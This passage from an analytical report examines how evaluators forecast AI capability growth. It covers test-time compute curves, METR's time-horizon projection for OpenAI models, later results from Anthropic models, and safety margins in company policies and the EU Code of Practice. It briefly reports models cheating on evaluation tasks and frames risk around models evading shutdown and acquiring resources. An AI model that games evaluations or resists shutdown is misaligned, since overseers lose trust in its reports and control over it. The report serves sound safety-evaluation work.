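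Starting again is one way to do that. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. On small budgets the single attempt did better, because each of the ten short attempts had too few tokens to make much progress. The table gives the budget at which the ten attempts began to score higher than the single one, and the average scores at the largest budget.

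| Benchmark | Total budget at which ten attempts took the lead (tokens) | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 23,000 | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 219,000 | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 5–10 million | 66% | 72% |
| FrontierMath | 9–10 million | 63% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23–30 million | 67% | 70% |

Khatri and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in training. An evaluator who compared the two strategies on SWE-Bench Pro at 10 million tokens would have chosen the single attempt, which was the weaker strategy at 30 million. The advantage of ten attempts also tended to be smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten attempts than with one, even at the largest budget.

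### The problem of estimating a ceiling

Since no success rate can exceed 100%, every curve must flatten eventually, but fitting an S-shaped curve is an unreliable way to estimate the ceiling. METR doesn't fit one to its trend in time horizons because the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". That trend is over calendar time, but the same mathematics applies to tokens or training.

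Early results contain almost no information about a logistic curve's ceiling, so a ceiling fitted to them mostly reflects noise. For example, two curves with ceilings of 40% and 100% can both start at 1% and at first nearly double with each doubling of the budget. After three doublings of the budget they reach 6.8% and 7.5%, a difference few tests could detect, but after ten they reach 39% and 91%. Khatri and colleagues could estimate their ceiling because their data already covered most of the curve.

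Choosing a different curve doesn't solve the problem. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared Khatri's curve, which levels off at a ceiling, with a simpler one in which the score rises without limit, by a fixed amount for each doubling of training compute. Both fitted the observed results almost perfectly, with an average $R^2$ (the share of variation that a curve explains) above 0.99. Scores usually flatten only late in training, after more compute than most research groups can afford. Extrapolating to twice the compute was highly reliable in mathematics and for average scores, but less so for coding and planning.

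A safety forecast may need to extrapolate much further than a factor of two, since a determined user might spend ten or a hundred times as much as the evaluators did. AISI lists how to estimate high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question and is developing methods for it. In the meantime, evaluators can publish the whole curve of score against budget, as Brown proposes in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, so that readers can see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

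Evaluators can also test their extrapolation by fitting the curve to the lower half of their budgets and predicting performance at the upper half. If the predictions are poor, a forecast beyond the largest budget deserves little weight. Accurate predictions support extrapolating a similar distance beyond the largest budget, as long as the model and scaffold stay the same.

Beyond that distance, a range shows the uncertainty better than a single number. AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget. It gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. At 500 million tokens, the model would score 48% if the trend continued and 30% if gains stopped at 50 million. A developer with a threshold at 40% can't call the model safe just by assuming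 a plateau. Runs at 50 million tokens cost AISI an average of about $10, so if costs rise in proportion, the developer could try the hardest tasks at 500 million for around $100 a run.

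## METR's six-month projection from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, METR forecast progress over calendar time. Unlike a forecast over token budgets for a single existing model, this forecast covered future models. METR measured the model's task time horizon, estimated the longest horizon that OpenAI's models could plausibly reach by April 2026, and judged whether a model at that level could cause a catastrophe.

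The projection covers OpenAI's next models as well as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it allows for gains from both retraining and better elicitation. That is probably more than one fixed model would gain in six months.

### The measurement

METR's main estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August. Different scoring choices would have changed the new estimate by up to several months of progress.

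| Scoring | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 2h42m | 1h15m to 5h50m |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3h28m | |
| Cheating runs count as successes | 3h50m | |
| Both changes | about 5h15m | 2h to 17h24m |

METR had good reasons for its main estimate. A monitoring model flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and staff confirmed 14 of them. METR looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs, so removing those tasks biases the score upwards. Removing them also lengthened GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%. Still, the two changes together nearly double the horizon, and the upper end of the last interval is already above the limit that METR later projected for April.

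### From 2h42m to 13h25m

To project the horizon forward, METR randomly resampled its test data many times. From each sample, it estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and the rate at which the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past few years. Both estimates have to come from the same sample because their errors are correlated. For instance, a sample with many easy tasks lengthens every model's estimated horizon.

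METR then extended each redraw's trend:

$$H_i(t) = H_i \times 2^{(t+60)/D_i}$$

Here $H_i$ is the model's horizon in redraw $i$, $D_i$ is the doubling time in days, and $t$ is the number of days since the model's release. The extra 60 days allow for the possibility that OpenAI was already using an equally capable model internally two months before the release. With a doubling time of seven months, the extra days lengthen the projected horizon by about a fifth.

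For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only 2.5% of the redraws exceeded, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR used 20 hours as its final ceiling because it believed most other ways of extrapolating the trend would stay below that. When METR chose the 60 days, OpenAI had not yet told it anything relevant. Confidential information from OpenAI later made METR more confident in the ceiling.

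By the end of April, about seven and a half months would have passed, including the 60 days. The best estimate for that date depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's original research found a long-run doubling time of about seven months and a recent one of about four. In early 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks, and recalculated the rates.

| Trend | Doubling time | Best estimate for April 2026 |
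|---|---|---|
| Long-run, original research | 7 months | 5h40m |
| Recent, original research | 4 months | 9h55m |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 9h |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 11h30m |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 16h |

The last row is higher than METR's worst case. The comparison is rough, because these trends include models from all developers, whereas METR's projection used only OpenAI's. But it suggests that the choice of starting year can matter more than the choice of percentile.

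METR called its extrapolation aggressive, but most of its caution seems to come from uncertainty about the current horizon. The top of the measurement interval is 2.16 times the central estimate. With a seven-month doubling time, the forecast is 5h40m, and multiplying it by 2.16 gives 12h15m, close to METR's result. Doing the same with a four-month doubling time gives over 21 hours, which exceeds even the rounded ceiling, so the projection probably assumed growth closer to the seven-month rate.

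Some evidence favors a slower rate. Between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, time horizons crossed the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length. Part of the rapid growth since 2023 may therefore have been unusually easy. An increase from 3 hours to 13 lies above that range and would not benefit in the same way.

### Why the bound rises with the forecast horizon

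Damping lowers the best estimate of a distant gain, but uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast, so the gap between the best estimate and an upper percentile widens.

The table below illustrates this with a doubling time of seven months. It assumes that errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and that the growth rate's standard error is about a quarter of the rate, which reproduces METR's figure for April.

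| Time after the report | Best estimate | 97.5th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (only the 60 days) | 3h20m | 7h10m | 2.2 |
| 5.5 months | 5h40m | 13h25m | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 10h50m | 31h | 2.9 |
| 24 months | 35h | 165h | 4.7 |

Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that growth stops immediately. The median for April falls by a third, from 5h40m to about 3h50m. The 97.5th percentile falls only to about 11h40m, because it mostly reflects the cases in which growth continues. If the evaluator instead cut the original 97.5th percentile by a third, the result would be about 9 hours, and the chance of exceeding it would be about 8% instead of 2.5%.

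A safety evaluator should therefore apply any horizon discount to the expected gain before calculating the percentile. By two years the bound is so high that it would rule out almost nothing, which is a good reason to forecast only six months ahead and then measure again.

### From hours to a risk judgement

METR considered whether OpenAI's next models could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, and whether the models could acquire and keep resources and evade shutdown without human help. It thought each ability would require a time horizon longer than 20 hours.

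Under that ceiling, models would still fail at least half the time on tasks that take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. METR's examples include rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it and writing a program that tells people when and where to stargaze. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it made five attempts at the stargazing program and five at a text-based adventure game, and failed all ten. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which puts it between roughly 3 hours 20 minutes and 5 hours.

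METR then argued that agents do worse in real work than in its tests. Earlier agents had solved many hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers gained little or nothing from AI tools, even on short tasks.

The argument against a tenfold speed-up also relied on the time people need to check code. If checking takes a fraction $r$ of the time that writing would have taken, the work can speed up by a factor of at most $1/r$. METR thought that understanding and correcting AI code takes more than 10% of the writing time in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require models reliable enough to work with very little checking.

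This reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much shorter a real-world horizon would be than a benchmark horizon. If it were a tenth as long, a 20-hour ceiling would leave a large margin. That margin would disappear, without any change in the benchmark trend, if models became as dependable in messy work as in tests.

METR also relied on statements from OpenAI without verifying them. OpenAI said it hadn't suppressed the model's capabilities, knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, though METR said the review hadn't changed its conclusions.

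The whole forecast assumed no *trend-break*, such as an algorithmic breakthrough or an exceptionally large increase in compute. METR said that it couldn't rule one out, so 2.5% isn't the overall chance of exceeding 13h25m. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a trend-break, and half of all trend-breaks would take the horizon past the bound. The overall chance is then

$$0.9 \times 2.5\% + 0.1 \times 50\% \approx 7\%$$

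Most of the risk in this example comes from the possibility that METR excluded. Raising the percentile from 97.5 to 99 would barely help.

METR fixed one weakness in its earlier assessment of GPT-5. That assessment had covered further development up to a capability gain as large as the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. METR recognised that this was circular, because it was assuming a limit on the capability gain it meant to predict. The new report instead specified six months of development, a period anyone can check by date.

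### What OpenAI's models scored

OpenAI's public models stayed well below the bound. METR put GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex at roughly six and a half hours in February 2026. In April it put GPT-5.4 at about 5.7 hours, almost the same as the seven-month trend's estimate of 5h40m. But GPT-5.4's result, like GPT-5.6 Sol's later, depended on how METR treated cheating. If cheating runs counted as successes, GPT-5.4's horizon was about 13 hours, just under the bound.

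The comparison is less exact because METR made the projection with a suite of 170 tasks and measured the later models with one of 228. The new tasks lengthened GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Applying those factors to METR's bound gives about 15 to 21 hours on the new suite, so OpenAI's models were probably even further below the bound than they appear without the adjustment.

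METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 by May, although AISI had found that the model's hacking ability was well above the earlier trend. The bound also applied to OpenAI's unreleased models, which outsiders can't check. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was later below 13h25m under METR's usual rule for runs in which the model cheated.

A single success provides little evidence that the bound was set at the right level. A bound with only an 80% chance of holding would usually have held too. To check a 97.5th percentile properly, METR would have to publish many such projections and count how many fail.

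### Anthropic's models reach the bound

Claude Opus 4.6 was the first public model to come close to the bound METR had projected for OpenAI. In February 2026, METR estimated the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, just above that bound. In March, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours. The central estimate had fallen just below the bound, although the model had not changed.

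In May, METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This is above 13h25m but not clearly above the 20-hour ceiling. If 16 hours is the central estimate and the lower part of the interval is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 70% chance that the true horizon was above 13h25m.

The projection covered only OpenAI, so these results don't refute it. But if it had been used as a forecast for the whole industry, the results would have been close to its limit, or past it, within the six months. An evaluator who wants to know what attackers or competitors could soon do needs a forecast for the best model from any developer, because a forecast based on one company's model leaves out the chance that another company moves ahead.

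Cotra, who works at METR, had made such a forecast on 14 January. The best horizon at the time was about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Mythos Preview passed the 20th percentile for December at least seven months early.

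The results differ at the 80% success rate. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%, a ratio of nearly 14. In its November report, METR had expected a ratio of about 4. For tasks that need 80% reliability, Opus 4.6 was therefore much less capable than its headline horizon suggested. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours, within the range implied by METR's projection.

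### Running out of hard tasks

METR's estimates became unreliable as models approached the bound. To fit a 50% horizon well, METR needs enough tasks shorter and longer than that horizon, and few of its tasks were long enough for Opus 4.6 to fail. The November report contained an early sign of this problem. METR had combined the best result any model had achieved on each task into one imaginary agent, whose horizon was about 10 hours, or 15h35m without the faulty tasks. METR warned that these figures were biased upwards because the agent got the luckiest result on every task.

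Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. This helped at first, lowering the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. However, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human completion times, and METR used estimated times for the rest. In May 2026, METR added its warning about estimates above 16 hours.

A 20-hour ceiling is hard to enforce with these tasks because METR couldn't have distinguished a model at 19 hours from one at 25. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing a threshold that the test can measure, or by building longer tasks before models exceed the range of the existing ones. METR (2026) notes that different reasonable ways of adding longer tasks could produce quite different trends. For example, its existing tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes a person months requires collaboration.

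Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people also matter more for a fixed ceiling than for a growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such errors affect all the tasks equally, METR could be right about how fast models are improving but wrong about when they will reach 20 hours.

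### Was there a trend-break?

In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether its models' scores on a combined benchmark index had begun to rise faster. It fitted one line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it split the data. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI models.

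The forecast depends heavily on which ratio in that range is used. Naam reports a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% time horizon corresponds to about five points on Epoch AI's index, which is similar to Anthropic's. If the relationship also holds for Anthropic's index and for 50% horizons, a ratio of 1.86 shortens a seven-month doubling time to 3.8 months, and a ratio of 4.3 shortens it to 1.6 months. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the best estimate for April would be about 10h45m with the lower ratio and 66 hours with the higher one. With so few recent models on the second line, the higher ratio could easily be mostly noise.

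Such a test also cannot easily distinguish a one-off jump from faster growth. A one-time doubling makes every later forecast twice as high. If the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.5, the forecast is also twice as high after seven months, but four times as high after fourteen. Evaluators may therefore need more than half a year of new models to tell which has happened. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by the old rate of progress. That explanation no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and the estimated ratio rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

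The strongest evidence for faster growth comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to thezvi's account, capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. This differs from Anthropic's explanation in April, although AI may have contributed more as the year went on. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explained much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

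METR dates the start of the acceleration at Anthropic to a month before the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but didn't publish its estimate of the acceleration until a year later. A company could therefore be in the middle of a trend-break while an evaluator still assumes that none will occur. METR said in the November report that it hoped to work with developers to catch trend-breaks early. This seems to require access to unreleased models, since the public ones didn't show the change clearly.

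### Newer evidence on real work

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements for work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer tasks than before, and open-ended tasks that require judgement. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where judgement mattered. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

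Data from inside OpenAI support METR's view that benchmarks overstate practical ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed real research tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, far below METR's 13h25m bound for April. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run trained models.

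Naam calculates that the 80% horizon for real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas extrapolations from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. Much of that difference may come from how people estimate task length. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the work could be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

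METR is also trying a method that doesn't depend on task lengths. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task doesn't need a pass mark that all strong models eventually reach, and the result includes the time people spend directing and checking the model. But the pilot covers only one task, with an exact score. To use this method for forecasting, METR would need to repeat the comparison across many kinds of research and several generations of models.

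## Safety margins in company policies and the EU Code of Practice

METR could publish a six-month ceiling for OpenAI's models, but it could not make OpenAI act if a model approached it. Forecasts bind developers only through company policies and laws. The current rules are fairly specific about when a developer must test again but very vague about how large a safety margin should be.

### Anthropic's triggers for a new assessment

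Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It also required staff to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to retest after every three months of post-training improvements. In October 2024 Anthropic removed the buffer and the 1% rule, and required retesting after six months of improvements instead of three.

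Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required staff to carry out a comprehensive assessment of any new or existing model that was "notably more capable" than the last one they had assessed this way. A model qualified if its results on automated tests in risky domains were equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. A model would therefore still come up for assessment even if nobody had retrained it.

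In the assessment, staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". By "widely accessible", Anthropic meant techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. The margin therefore covered ordinary progress but not surprises, much as METR's projection left out trend-breaks. Anthropic also promised some headroom in case someone stole the model in the following months or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, though it called these effects very difficult to estimate.

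Staff also had to forecast informally how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve before the next comprehensive test, and how the model would then do on the same tasks. Anthropic hoped eventually to make these forecasts good enough to rely on for risk judgements, which implies that they weren't yet. If staff couldn't show that the model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it and apply stronger safeguards.

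On paper, this comes close to making a forecast a duty. But Anthropic never specified how likely a crossing had to be for the case to fail, which left room for the later disputes over its staff surveys.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. That is a fair reason, but the buffer was large enough for the old schedule. At Anthropic's informal rate of threefold a year, three months of elicitation are worth a factor of about 1.3. Combined with a fourfold increase in effective compute, this gives a factor of 5.3, so a model just short of both triggers would have stayed within the buffer. With six months of elicitation, the combined factor would have been 6.9, which exceeds the buffer.

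### What Anthropic kept in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this structure. Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, includes the fourfold trigger, the six-month trigger and the informal forecasts only in its list of past changes.

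Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

The longest possible wait for a reassessment of an existing model has hardly changed. Under version 2.2, six months could pass before an assessment began, and Anthropic aimed to finish it in about a month. Now the cut-off date for a Risk Report's information can be up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can come six months after publication. If someone publishes a powerful scaffold the day after the cut-off date, about seven months could pass before Anthropic has to account for it in a Risk Report.

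But the duty itself is weaker. Only new or newly assessed models trigger the extra analyses, so Anthropic can wait until the next regular report to address a better scaffold for an old public model. That report must present evaluations and other evidence for each model, but Anthropic doesn't promise to rerun the tests with newer methods. It also no longer promises headroom for stolen or modified models.

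Anthropic still uses one forecast, in its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. This forecast covers the overall pace of progress, so it wouldn't capture what six more months of elicitation could add to one model. Crossing the threshold also has limited consequences. Anthropic must then get outside review if it significantly redacts the report, but it commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

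Dropping the informal forecasts seems a mistake. They were too vague to base decisions on, but Anthropic could have compared each one with the next test's results, and a series of such comparisons would have been the best evidence for how large a margin should be.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into its early-warning evaluations by setting the alert threshold below the capability level it considers critical, so that the alert should come before a model reaches that level. If progress speeds up and the margin no longer looks adequate, DeepMind may test more often or adjust the threshold.

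For example, suppose the critical level is a score of 60, the alert is at 45, and models gain 5 points a month. The alert gives three months' notice. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the notice shrinks to six weeks. To restore three months' notice, DeepMind would have to lower the alert to 30.

This design is sensible because the margin grows with the rate of progress, but DeepMind doesn't have to make the adjustment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by SaferAI, also points to a change between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of DeepMind's policy. In the older version, DeepMind said it would update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) through further testing and revised threat models. In the newer one, it "may" update them if monitoring after release makes that necessary.

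In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to reassess models "as needed". The framework has two main levels of capability, High and Critical, and OpenAI commits to halting further development at the Critical level if its safeguards fall short. OpenAI doesn't state the size of its safety margin either, so outsiders can't tell how much later improvement it has allowed for. These descriptions apply to the versions that SaferAI assessed in 2025.

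### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also show this in other ways. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

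In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues make a safety margin compulsory for signatories. Under Measure 4.1, a developer must define measurable risk tiers, mostly in terms of capabilities, and include a margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take account of uncertainty about the following:

- the sources of risk, for example "capability improvements after the time of assessment"
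- the assessment itself, for example "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments"
- the safeguards, for example the chance that someone gets around them

The Code therefore covers both current and future elicitation gaps, though it gives these as examples. Its only requirement on the margin's size is that it be "appropriate".

Historical accuracy is the most useful of the examples, because it would let a developer calculate part of the margin, provided the developer has kept a record of its forecasts. Suppose a developer has made five half-yearly forecasts of a test score, and the true scores were 3, 5, –1, 8 and 5 points above them. On average the forecasts were 4 points too low, so the developer should add 4 points to the next one, plus an allowance for how much the errors vary.

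The Code also contains several duties that look ahead, over different periods:

| Measure | What the developer must do | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have reached | none fixed |
| 1.3 | Check whether its safety framework suits the way it expects to develop and release models | next 12 months |
| 4.2 | Act if a risk will foreseeably stop being acceptable | "soon" |
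| 7.3 | Describe how it plans to develop the model further and how later versions may differ | next 6 months |
| 7.6 | Update its report on its most capable models | at least every 6 months, with exceptions |

Measure 4.2 is the clearest example of a duty based on a forecast. If a developer can foresee that a risk will "soon" become unacceptable, it must make sure the risk will remain acceptable before it continues, even if the model is safe enough today. The Code doesn't define "soon", which largely determines when this duty applies.

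Developers may give their estimates under Measure 1.1 as date ranges or probability distributions, and may draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other companies. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Signatories discussed these forecasts in March 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that they met the EU's AI Office again in July to discuss the safety chapter. Like METR's projection from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the Measure 1.1 estimates are about a company's future models, not the gain from better elicitation of a model already on sale.

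Appendix 3.2 sets the standard for the starting measurement. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as requiring developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both what potential attackers could do and how people will use the model. The examples include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning, prompts and the amount of computation per task. This should reduce the part of the elicitation gap present on the day of the test, so the margin has less to cover.

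Developers must also update their report between the six-monthly dates if they have good reason to think its conclusion no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues give the examples of further post-training, access to more tools, more computation per task, and better evaluation methods. Developers must then redo any parts of the risk assessment that are no longer appropriate. This requirement is stronger than Anthropic's current rule because an improvement in elicitation can by itself require a new assessment.

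Under one exception, though, a developer can skip the six-monthly update for a model it considers "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially. This leaves a gap because, as in Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview, the scores don't show how much each model would gain from a better scaffold.

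### How the company policies scored

In December 2025, SaferAI graded the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, including how a company factors post-training enhancements into its capability assessments. For full marks on this criterion, a company would have to document its method, or state the size of its margin for later enhancements and justify it with forecasts based on past progress. The margin should also account for the large gains reasoning models can get from more computation per task.

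No company scored above 50%. The table gives this score for seven of the companies, along with their scores for matching attackers' elicitation and for testing regularly.

| Company | Later enhancements | Matching attackers' elicitation | Frequency of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 90% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 50% | 10% |
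| Meta | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The other five companies (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and xAI) scored 0% for later enhancements. Microsoft earned its 50% by promising to re-evaluate models at least every six months to check on progress in fine-tuning and tools. Naver, a South Korean company, tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, but its policy doesn't address elicitation.

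OpenAI scored highest for its description of how to elicit a model properly, but it had no schedule for repeating the elicitation.

Anthropic's scores are for version 2 of its policy. Version 3.4 would probably score lower on later enhancements, and it would lose its full mark for frequency, which requires triggers based on both training progress and time. The scores measure written commitments, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that practice may differ. The overall ranking is a poor guide to elicitation margins because the criterion for later enhancements makes up less than 1% of the total score.

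### A proposed number

The company policies and the Code give many numbers for when to test, but none of the current versions discussed here sets the size of the safety margin or includes a horizon discount, which would make a projected gain count for less the further ahead it lies. The closest equivalent to a horizon discount is the retest interval, which works as a cut-off.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggested that regulators who base rules on training compute could add a buffer of about an order of magnitude for future post-training enhancements. A regulator worried about models trained with $10^{26}$ operations would then apply the rules from $10^{25}$. The paper said gains from enhancements could be expected to have some limit for the foreseeable future, which is presumably why a fixed buffer seemed workable.

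If gains grow threefold a year, a tenfold buffer lasts about 25 months, and if they grow tenfold a year, it lasts 12. Both periods are ample for a hosted model that the developer retests every six months. But two fivefold enhancements that combine fully would exceed the buffer immediately. Reasoning training could also exceed it, since Epoch AI's central estimate for that gain was about tenfold in one comparison.

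### Can better elicitation use up a margin at once?

In 2024, critics objected that safety margins assume a gap between the warning signs and the danger. If a model could go from showing no warning signs to having the dangerous ability in a single step, the developer would get no warning. Critics added that even if there is a gap, a better elicitation method could suddenly close it for a model already in use.

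Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has written that developers can forecast how elicitation will improve, monitor how it actually does, and rerun their tests as methods get better. The margin then has to last only until the next test, so the developer doesn't need to predict every future technique.

This addresses the worry about gradual progress well, but only partly addresses the worry about jumps. Suppose an outsider publishes a scaffold that takes a hosted model past a threshold. A developer that tests every six months and needs one month to respond would leave the model without adequate safeguards for four months on average, and seven at worst. If the developer watches for new scaffolds and starts a test within a week, the delay falls to about five weeks. The developer still needs some margin for jumps to cover that delay.

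Monitoring also misses methods that attackers keep to themselves. Samwald and colleagues list ways to look for these, including checking public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use a model. A developer that hosts its model can also look directly at what users do with it.

Large jumps have often come from the developer's own training, as with reasoning training. The objection is weaker for these jumps, because the developer can test the new version before release and hold it back if it crosses the warning threshold and the dangerous level at once. This works only if the developer also tests before internal use, since a dangerous model can do harm inside the company too.

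### How much margin does frequent testing save?

The table shows roughly how far below a threshold the hypothetical model from earlier, which scored 40 and gained 5 points last month, would have to score to keep the chance of crossing at 5%. The estimates use the same errors as before and allow one month to respond. The last row is for a developer that can't respond for three years.

| Retest interval | Forecast horizon | Margin if gains continue in a straight line | Margin if gains fade by a factor of 0.6 a month |
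|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 20 points | 14 points |
| 3 months | 4 months | 32 points | 18 points |
| 6 months | 7 months | 50 points | 22 points |
| none | 36 months | more than the whole scale | 38 points |

The two assumptions about future gains lead to margins that differ by less than 6 points with monthly tests but by 28 points with half-yearly tests. Frequent testing therefore helps mainly because developers don't need to know how quickly elicitation gains fade.

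The table leaves out a drawback of frequent testing, which is that rushed tests can understate what the model does today. Anthropic said it dropped the three-month schedule because it forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. If gains fade, moving from half-yearly to monthly tests reduces the margin by about 8 points, so the change isn't worthwhile if the rushed tests miss more than 8 points of capability.

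Developers can avoid some of this by running a full assessment twice a year and small tests in between. When a promising scaffold appears, they could try it first on the tasks the model failed last time, and repeat the full assessment only if the model now solves several of them. The Code allows for this through "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that the developer chooses, such as a date, a change in the tools available, or an increase in computation per task.

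### Why retesting fails for published weights

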